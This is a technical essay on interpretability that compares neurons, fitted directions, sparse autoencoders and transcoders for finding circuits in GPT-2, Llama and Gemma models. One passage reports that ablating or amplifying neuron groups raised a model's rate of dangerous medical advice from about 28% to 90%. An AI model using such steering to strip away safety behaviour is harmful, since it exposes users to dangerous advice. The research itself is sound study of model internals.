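Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Large has 5,120 neurons that write to a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, so changes along at least 3,840 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the layer's output. A fitted direction can combine one of these dimensions that varies between prompts with a dimension that does affect the output but normally hardly varies.

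Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for such directions in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They swapped activations between prompts that mention the names in opposite orders:

| What they swapped at layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| A fitted direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
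| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A fitted direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping along the fitted MLP direction nearly halved the logit difference, although swapping the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good reason to doubt that the direction reveals anything the MLP had learned. The direction in the residual stream did much better in their tests, and they recommend fitting directions there.

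Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary activations often vary along disconnected dimensions, so a genuine direction can fail a test that removes its disconnected part. In the toy network, they apply this test to the third unit, which does carry the signal, and the output after the swap falls from 5 to 1.8.

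Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining vector to length 1, but this calculation doesn't. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the shortfall larger, but the output with rescaling is 5, so there is no shortfall. The suspicious direction also gives 5, because removing the disconnected part leaves the same vector in both cases. The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this toy network, whose output is a single number. GPT-2's MLPs have many more output dimensions, so the test can be informative there.

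Wu and colleagues' objection to the measurements is more convincing. They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and note that the logit difference can fall sharply when little has happened. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended using logit difference, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so even an important one may not change it alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual-recall experiments in GPT-2 XL for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair, though the name experiments used separate test sentences.

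Neuron 892 passes the simplest of these checks, because patching its whole layer had about the same effect as patching the neuron alone, whereas the suspicious direction in GPT-2 Small had an effect that its whole layer lacked. A single neuron also can't join a varying part to an unrelated part that produces the effect, as that direction did, because the activation that varies is the number that multiplies the neuron's output weights.

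### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels or hypotheses. It takes an activation vector x, often from the residual stream, and tries to rebuild it from a small number of directions:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each row of the matrix E is a direction for detecting one learned feature, and z contains the features' activations. Each column of D is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction, x̂. The vectors b and c are biases. Training adjusts all four to reduce

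‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions instead keep only the k largest activations.

The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a set of autoencoders by Joseph Bloom as the standard ones for GPT-2 Small. Each has 24,576 features for a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

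This objective doesn't include the model's output. A feature can therefore help rebuild the activations without affecting any prediction, and a small error can change the predictions a lot if it removes something that later layers use. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives such figures for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. With 768 features, the reconstruction recovered 91.5% of the loss in prediction quality caused by zeroing the stream. With 12,288 features, it recovered 97.1%. Zeroing the stream does enormous damage, so even the remaining 2.9% can matter. If zeroing raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 5, that remainder would be about 0.15, roughly five times the increase from removing LayerNorm in GPT-2 XL. Measured against mean ablation,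 the 12,288-feature autoencoder recovered 95.8%.

Dictionary size also affects what counts as a feature. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it makes it hard to say that either dictionary has found the model's true units.

A related problem, feature absorption, arises from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model has a direction f for "starts with a vowel" and a perpendicular direction g for "apple", both of length 1. The word "apple" activates both, so its activation vector is f + g. An autoencoder could reconstruct this vector with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2. It could also use one feature of length 1 that points along f + g, with an activation of √2. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is only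 about 1.41.

Training therefore favours an "apple" feature that includes the vowel information, and a vowel feature that does not activate on "apple". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption reduces the penalty without affecting reconstruction whenever one feature occurs only alongside a more general one. Labelling the vowel feature "starts with a vowel" would be nearly right, but would miss exceptions, such as "apple", that have no counterpart in the model.

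### Transcoders

Features from sparse autoencoders are hard to use for tracing computation through an MLP. A feature before the MLP usually affects many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a feature after it depends on many neurons, so the strength of the connection between the two features can differ from prompt to prompt.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder has the same form as the sparse autoencoder above, but x is now the MLP's input and training compares the result with the MLP's output:

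‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

A transcoder is therefore a wider MLP that imitates the original with far fewer active units. The contribution of one transcoder feature to the input of another in a later layer, at the same position, is

activation of the earlier feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

if one ignores LayerNorm's scaling. Only the activation depends on the prompt. This is a real advantage over sparse autoencoders, but neurons have it too, since the formula for tracing a neuron's inputs has the same form. What transcoders add is sparsity, and perhaps clearer meanings.

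Dunefsky and colleagues tested the second point on Pythia-410M by examining 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. They didn't include neurons in the comparison. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

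How well transcoders imitate an MLP seems to depend on the model. In GPT-2 Small, they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that in Gemma 2 2B they damaged predictions more than the autoencoders did at the same sparsity, and suggests Gemma's gated MLPs as one possible reason. GPT-2 Large has ungated MLPs, like GPT-2 Small, so the GPT-2 Small result is probably the better guide.

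*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) improves the imitation by adding a linear term, Sx, where S is another learned matrix. This leaves less for the sparse features to compute, but it moves part of the layer's computation into a term that isn't sparse.

### "A" and "an" in transcoder features

Hanna and Ameisen's study of Qwen-3 applies a direction-based method to the choice between "a" and "an", the same choice that led to neuron 892. They had Claude 4 Sonnet generate descriptions of professions and objects, then filtered these by hand and rewrote some. Of the resulting 458 descriptions, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt began with a completed example, because the models didn't do the task without one. They took their features from existing transcoders, which have 163,840 per layer.

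For each prompt, they replaced every MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The substitute model therefore matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt. They also held attention patterns and LayerNorm's divisors constant. This makes the direct paths between features linear, so they could calculate each direct effect exactly. They kept at most 7,500 features per prompt and pruned the graph of these effects further before labelling groups of features by hand.

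This gave a chain from "accountant" to "an" for the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". To find the features at the start of such chains automatically, they looked for features active at the last word of the prompt that either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. Researchers use the same kinds of evidence to label neurons, and it can mislead in the same ways here.

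More of the influence on the output passed through these noun features when the models correctly chose "an" than when they failed, but the share was never large. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the rest came from features that promote an article without favouring "a" or "an". The swap between apple and lemon hides such features.

The interventions are better evidence than the graph. Hanna and Ameisen changed a feature's activation and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, so the transcoder didn't have to reproduce that output perfectly. They also checked that boosting random active features, unlike boosting the noun features, didn't improve performance.

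Hanna and Ameisen found a pattern similar to the one for "an accountant" in prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the number 1 calls for "is". This case is harder to explain without planning, because the model seems less likely to treat "is 1 dog left" as a single expression than "an accountant".

The study explains much more of the computation than the patch of neuron 892 does, and on hundreds of prompts instead of one. But the graphs don't show why attention heads attend where they do or what the error terms contain. Some of the better coverage also comes from the larger experiment rather than from using features, since one could repeat the apple and lemon swap on hundreds of prompts without training anything.

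### What changes when the unit is a neuron

The practical differences are easiest to see side by side:

| Unit | What one has to fit | What it needs besides text | Do the units add up to the activations or output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, with the layer's bias |
| Probe or difference of means | One direction per property | Labels | No, each covers one property |
| DAS direction | A rotation | A causal model and its predicted answers | Yes, but most rotated coordinates have no interpretation |
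| Sparse autoencoder feature | A dictionary for each location | Nothing | Only with an error term |
| Transcoder feature | A substitute for each MLP | Nothing | Only with an error term |

Neurons are also the only units here that certainly exist before the analysis. Splitting and absorption show that a dictionary's units depend partly on its size and penalty. Supporters of the other methods would reply that training only uncovers directions the model already uses, which may be true of some directions.

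Intervening on a neuron is similar to intervening on a learned feature, since changing the activation of either adds a multiple of its output direction to the model's activations. But the model itself computes a neuron's activation, while a feature's activation comes from the fitted encoder.

Nobody seems to have published a sparse autoencoder or transcoder study of GPT-2 Large, so there seems to be no published learned feature from that model to compare with neuron 892. Someone may have trained one and released it without a paper. The work on GPT-2 described here used Small, apart from Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts in XL.

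Training a set of transcoders for GPT-2 Large would be feasible but not trivial. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), training each dictionary for GPT-2 Small took 20 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used a billion tokens of text. At that speed, 36 transcoders for GPT-2 Large would take 720 hours, and probably more because its layers are wider. With the same ratio of 32 features per dimension, each transcoder would have 40,960 features and about 105 million parameters. Together they would have about 3.8 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the model.

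## Circuits built from neurons against circuits built from learned features

The best-known evidence that learned features make smaller circuits than neurons comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, and looked for the features or neurons that make it choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

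But they used "neuron" for any direction that lines up with an axis of one of the model's vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their neurons were the coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. None of these has a privileged basis, so the comparison left out neurons like 892 in GPT-2 Large. When Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared learned features with the hidden units of the MLP, the gap nearly vanished.

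### What the first comparison counted

The small circuits of Marks and colleagues also relied on error terms. Their autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and whatever an autoencoder missed at one place in the model could be included in the circuit as a single node. Each error node is a vector of 512 numbers, so counting it as one unit makes the circuit look smaller than it is. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream badly hurt the model's performance, and even large feature circuits couldn't fully restore it. Removing only the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage.

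Another of their results is harder to attribute to error terms. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error term left in place. Producing the same effect with coordinates required ablating hundreds.

Circuit size also depends on the sentence. For sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, the circuit that Marks and colleagues examined by hand had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of the behaviour.

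Human raters found the learned features much easier to interpret than the coordinates, which made the features useful for editing. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They read the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and removed them. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 62% to 88%. Removing 55 coordinates raised it to only 75%, even though the researchers used labels from the balanced set to choose them. This is about what one would expect, since a single coordinate usually carries a small part of many things. The result is little evidence of how the same edit would work with MLP neurons.

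### Scoring a circuit

Both studies score circuits by faithfulness (ideally 1) and completeness (ideally 0). Let m(C) be the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms when every unit outside circuit C is set to its average activation. Then m(M) is the value for the intact model, and m(∅) is the value when all units are set to their average activations. C̄ is the set of units outside C.

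faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Both scores are ratios of averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel out. Suppose the baseline m(∅) is 0 and the intact model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two sentences. A circuit with logit differences of 7 and 1 has a faithfulness of 1, although it matches the model on neither sentence.

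Within each type of sentence, the subject and the verb always come in the same places, so the average activations also still carry the information that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to add whether the subject is singular or plural. The apple and lemon experiment had the same limitation.

### The comparison with MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. They took four types of sentence from Marks and colleagues:

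| Type | Start of the sentence | Right and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are, is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like, likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have, has |

For each type, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, with the relevant noun singular in one sentence and plural in the other. They then kept the top k units, set every other unit to its average activation, and scored the circuit on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for MLP neurons, for the coordinates that Marks and colleagues had called neurons, and for features from existing sparse autoencoders.

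Changing the unit from MLP output coordinates to MLP neurons made the biggest difference. With both ranked by integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output coordinates.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream are an inefficient way to represent a neuron's output. When neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large is active, it adds a multiple of one vector of 1,280 weights to the residual stream. A circuit could include the neuron as one node, but if those weights are spread out like random numbers, it would need about 160 output coordinates to keep half of the vector's squared length, even if it used the largest ones. Those coordinates would also contain parts of what thousands of other neurons write.

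The rankings in Llama fit this explanation. Importance was distributed more unevenly among MLP neurons than among output coordinates, with more extreme values, so a short list of neurons could capture more of the total importance. The top neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while the top output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

The ranking method accounted for the rest of the difference in size. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. Arora and colleagues then switched to relevance patching, which holds parts of each nonlinear operation constant during the backward pass, and this closed the gap with features trained on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.01% of the roughly 2.75 million neuron nodes in the sentence about the secretaries.

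Llama's gated neurons need one extra rule. The activation of such a neuron is the product of two values, and gradient-based attribution credits each value with the whole product. If the values are 3 and 4, each gets a credit of 12, and the total of 24 is twice the activation. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such values. This affects only the ranking, since they test the resulting circuits on the original model.

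The comparison gave learned features an advantage, because an error term could again count as a single node in a circuit, even though in Llama it is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Neurons did about as well without this advantage.

The result also held when Arora and colleagues varied the setup. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, MLP neurons again gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates and came close to learned features. In the smaller Gemma model, using autoencoders with about 65,000 features instead of about 16,000 made little difference. MLP neurons remained the best of the model's own units when the researchers ranked units without paired sentences, and when they replaced activations with zero instead of the average.

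Still, a short list of neurons isn't a full circuit, because a circuit also includes the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues tested these separately, starting from the top 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 possible connections. They needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. That is too many for a person to read, whereas someone could look through 200 neurons in a few days.

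A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. In a 500-node circuit for the sentences about the secretaries, the important neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and had to do with whether a noun is singular or plural. Those at the last word before the verb were in late layers and had to do with the form of the verb. Arora and colleagues worked this out from the texts that activate each neuron, because the automatic descriptions were often little help. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its description begins "words indicating qualities or categories".

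### A benchmark with a different verdict

In the comparison by Marks and colleagues, coordinates looked far worse than learned features. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used the same broad definition of a neuron but found that learned features were no better than coordinates. The two papers, both co-written by Aaron Mueller, reached different results largely because they measured different things.

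*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes a test of whether a method can isolate one intermediate step of a computation, such as carrying the one when adding two numbers. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a set of units holds the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

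To choose which coordinates or learned features to swap, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask on examples of the right answers. They also tested DAS, which fits the directions themselves to the predicted answers. The table shows some of the results, averaged over layers:

| Step to isolate | Model | DAS directions | Coordinates | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continent a city is in | Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
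| The country a city is in | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer in a list | Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Carrying the one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The benchmark reports scores for autoencoder features on 16 combinations of model and step. Coordinates scored higher than those features in all 16, sometimes by only a point, and DAS scored higher than coordinates in 15. In the remaining combination, Gemma on the step of carrying the one, every method scored at about chance.

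This score doesn't depend on how many units the mask selects, so a mask that swaps a thousand coordinates can score well as long as it doesn't affect the other steps. Coordinates can therefore isolate a step fairly well and still make very large circuits. A mask over tens of thousands of learned features may also be harder to train than one over a few thousand coordinates, particularly for the multiple-choice questions, which had only about 100 training examples.

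These results don't show how well MLP neurons would do, because the benchmark's coordinates come from the residual stream and the outputs of attention heads. They do show that fitting directions to the right answers helps, although this gives DAS an advantage that the autoencoders didn't have. Experiments by Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can also find directions the model doesn't normally use.

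The benchmark includes only one GPT-2 model, Small, and tests only its attention heads on the task with two names. The choice between coordinates and DAS directions mattered less there. The error in predicting the logit difference was 2.22 with coordinates and 2.20 with DAS for one variable, and 2.35 with coordinates and 2.08 with DAS for the other. The benchmark has no autoencoder results for GPT-2.

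Linear directions may not be the best units either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which one team improved on these results with non-linear maps from the activations to the units. But a more flexible map also has more ways to reach the right answer that the model doesn't use, so I'd like these maps to be tested on untrained networks, as Geiger and colleagues did with DAS.

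### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested whether a neuron circuit can show the steps of a computation. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had used learned features to study this question in one of the company's models, and found that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital, Austin.

Relevance patching found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. Arora and colleagues went through the automatic descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

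| Group | Neurons | Did changing the group change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

To change a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For the groups that worked, the effects matched the labels. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state.

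The Anthropic researchers found these same groups in a different model, with a different kind of unit. But Arora and colleagues were looking for those groups, and they left out over 90% of the circuit. They also chose a multiplier for each group, and a multiplier of −4 does far more than remove a neuron's contribution. Applying the same multipliers to random groups from the other 234 neurons would show how easily the answer changes.

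The experiment on a single neuron is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 was the most important member of the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same kind, so they never reversed its sign. On most of the questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

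This also shows that the neuron's role is limited. If the model answers "Texas", it has still identified the state Dallas is in. The neuron seems to promote capitals over states, much as neuron 892 promotes "an" over "a". Other neurons must supply the fact that the capital is Austin.

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from these circuits by hand. These neurons were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read, and they probably don't contain anything specific to Texas. But the model may still depend on them, as Qwen depended on the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities. A circuit without them is better at explaining how one answer differs from another than at explaining how the model produces an answer at all.

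The researchers see the number of neurons as the main problem, because a reasonably complete circuit still has too many for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. They also say their code uses the hardware inefficiently, although it avoids loading large autoencoders into memory.

The same method worked on addition. For each possible last digit of a sum, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron whose contribution distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. They also looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which is of little use for adding decimal numbers, and found none. Here too the automatic descriptions were misleading. One neuron that picks out sums ending in 7 was described as being about years in the history of US presidents.

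### Grouping and describing the neurons automatically

*ADAG* replaces the manual sorting. It measures how much each word of the prompt contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write a description of each group.

The method combines the two similarities by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, with a similarity of 0.9, but affect the answers differently, with a similarity of 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.5, which might put them in the same group, but their harmonic mean is 0.18. This matters because neurons that respond to the same words often push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, the method produced almost no pairs of neurons with completely opposite effects in the same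 group, whereas a standard clustering method produced about 10%.

*ADAG* also found that nearby words aren't enough to explain most neurons. The preceding eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama, which is another reason to be careful with descriptions based on short excerpts.

On the Texas circuit, descriptions written by language models predicted which words activate a group about as well as those written by a human expert, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. The models' descriptions were better at predicting the group's effect on the answers, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. This may be partly because the system generated 20 descriptions for each group and kept the highest-scoring one.

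The most useful test repeats the Dallas experiment without hand-picked neurons. The researchers chose the number of groups, but the system sorted the neurons and labelled the groups. They then set each group to zero, which avoids having to choose a multiplier. Before this, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled as promoting capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Zeroing a group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the 64 groups had little effect on their own, which gives some idea of what to expect from zeroing an unimportant group.

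They also applied the system to a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous medical advice. The user in the prompt complains about "ridiculous" advice and has five pills left over. About 28% of the model's replies were harmful. Zeroing a group of 13 neurons that responds to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The share of incoherent replies also rose, from 5% to 21% and 13% respectively, so the changes did more than disable a single safety check. Still, this is a practical use of neuron circuits to study a question whose answer the researchers didn't already know.

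### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

These studies all begin with a chosen task. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses repeatedly, whatever the task.

The researchers ran ten million prompts through the model. For each prompt, they used gradients to pick the five most important neurons in each layer for the model's top prediction. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

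To test a group on a new prompt, they chose some of the layers it spans and zeroed neurons at the last token in three ways. Zeroing the group's neurons in those layers had to change the prediction a lot, while zeroing all the other MLP neurons there had to change it very little. Zeroing both sets together had to change it a lot, because otherwise the layers might not matter for that prompt, in which case any group would pass the second test. They always kept a few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of prompts.

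One group of six neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the prediction with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The median was 4.99 when they zeroed the six neurons, and only 0.053 when they zeroed nearly all the other 86,010 neurons in those layers.

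These neurons make the next word fit a preceding "an", whereas neuron 892 promotes "an" itself.

Four neurons in those six layers were not zeroed because they are important on so many prompts. Three of them are also among the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed by hand. The two teams used different versions of the model and different datasets, so these neurons probably serve some general purpose.

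The six neurons are largely backups for one another. With the other neurons in their layers zeroed, removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction. Removing the two most important ones clearly damaged it, and removing a third damaged it much more. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time could easily conclude that none of the six matters. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

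Overall, the groups passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. In a smaller version of the experiment, they passed in at least one layer on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% after the researchers shuffled neurons between groups. So the groups do much better than chance, but passing by chance is not rare. Choosing neurons by activation alone did no better than shuffling, which agrees with Yu and Ananiadou's finding in GPT-2 Large that the most active neurons are a poor guide to which neurons support an answer.

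Most behaviour could still have a small neuron circuit even though the remaining 90% of prompts failed, because the method examines only the last token, puts each neuron in only one group at a time and can miss rare behaviours. When a prompt passes, the circuit explains only part of the prediction. In the "an" example, the model's other 26 layers and all its attention heads run as usual.

### What carries over to GPT-2 Large

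The reason for measuring inside the MLP applies to GPT-2 Large as much as to Llama. Its MLPs have four neurons for every output coordinate, close to Llama's 3.5. I expect circuits built from its MLP neurons to be much smaller than circuits built from its MLP output coordinates, though not necessarily 100 times smaller.

Circuits of neurons in GPT-2 Large may not be as small as circuits of learned features. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a model store more features while keeping its activations sparse. If so, older models without gates could need more neurons for the same behaviour. Their comparison can't settle this because Llama and Gemma both have gated MLPs. Pythia-70M doesn't, but Marks and colleagues measured only its output coordinates. Repeating their experiment with Pythia's MLP neurons would take little compute and be more informative about GPT-2 Large than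 another test on Llama.

Gates also let a single neuron have a large positive or a large negative activation, so it can push the residual stream in either direction along its output weights. Arora and colleagues describe the two signs separately, and the two descriptions are often unrelated. A neuron in GPT-2 Large can't have a large negative activation, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. This should make its neurons easier to describe, but it may also take two of them to do what one does in Llama.

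As for the ranking, relevance patching doesn't need the halving rule in GPT-2 Large, though its estimates for single neurons there remain unchecked.

The Dallas question is probably too hard for a model of this size, but subject-verb agreement isn't, and Finlayson and colleagues have already studied it in GPT-2 Large using coordinates of the residual stream. On a six-token prompt, the model has about 1.1 million neuron nodes. Someone could rank them, keep the top 200, and calculate the circuit's faithfulness and completeness without training anything. Building a circuit from learned features for comparison would first require training autoencoders or transcoders for the model.

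## Whether learned features correspond to single neurons

In Llama, circuits of neurons can be nearly as small as circuits of learned features, possibly because the two contain many of the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) noticed this overlap in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, when they built circuits for one model from both neurons and transcoder features. For many of the features, they found a neuron that had similar connections, promoted similar tokens and was active on similar texts.

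They then compared the weights of 13 public transcoders with the weights of the MLPs that the transcoders imitate. In the later layers of many models, features that nearly copy a single neuron accounted for about half of all feature activations. This is a change of view for Shabalin, who co-authored *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which treated it as widely accepted that most neurons are polysemantic. The evidence for the overlap is good, but it is weaker for the new paper's claim that only these near-copies match anything stable in the model.

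### What counts as a neuron feature

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Chance can't produce such a match, since in Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, the neuron closest to a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a distinct cluster, though the best cut-off varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

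Both the input and output directions matter when matching a feature to a neuron. The researchers took features whose output direction closely matched a neuron's and checked how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active. When the input directions had a similarity above 0.7, the prediction was almost perfect, with a typical AUROC of 0.98 or higher. When the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, the AUROC was only about 0.66, not far above chance. That second group had just 15 features, but the result is a reason to prefer the stricter threshold of 0.7.

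All 13 transcoders imitate gated MLPs, whose neurons have two input vectors each, p and q. The nonlinearity applies only to p · x and barely changes it when it is large and positive, so

activation ≈ (p · x)(q · x)

This grows fastest in the direction (q · x)p + (p · x)q. If both dot products are 3, that direction is 3(p + q), so the neuron is most sensitive to p + q. If p · x is 3 and q · x is −3, the activation is −9, and it becomes more negative fastest along p − q. A gated neuron therefore acts as two features. One responds to p + q and adds the neuron's output weights to the stream, while the other responds to p − q and subtracts them. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so a feature in its transcoders could match any of 20,480 candidates.

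This complication doesn't arise in GPT-2 Large because its neurons are ungated, and an ungated neuron detects just one direction, as Gerstner and Schütze point out. Looking for neuron features there would only require comparing each feature's two directions with each neuron's input and output weights.

### Late layers and early layers

The table gives the share of neuron features about two thirds of the way through several models, using the 0.6 threshold.

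| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The two columns differ so much because neuron features are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. Most features in a dictionary don't match a neuron, but many of the features active on a given text do.

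Whether they make up over half of late-layer activations depends on the threshold and the choice of layers. With a threshold of 0.7, the average share across the second half of each model reaches 50% in only 7 of the 13 transcoders. It ranges from 14% to 59%, compared with 10% to 46% in the first half. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from almost nothing in the first layers to over half around the middle. But in two of the 13 transcoders, the share is higher in the first half.

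The share of activations that come from neuron features also depends on how the transcoder is trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the 64 most active features at each position (TopK), neuron features made up 25% of activations in a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 13% in one of a million. When each feature had its own learned threshold for becoming active (JumpReLU), the share was about 47% at every size they tried.

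The contrast between early and late layers is clearer in circuits. The researchers built circuits for up to 200 short prompts per transcoder. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for every transcoder except Llama 3.2 1B's, where they made up about 38%. In the first third, they made up at most 33% for any transcoder.

One possible explanation is that early neurons are more polysemantic, so a transcoder gains less by copying them. This agrees with evidence from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that early MLP layers rely more on superposition. However, the early-layer share also varies with how the transcoder's training starts, so the model alone doesn't determine it.

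### Testing the rest of the dictionary

Most features in a dictionary don't match a single neuron. They could be real features spread over many neurons, or by-products of training the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran three tests to find out which.

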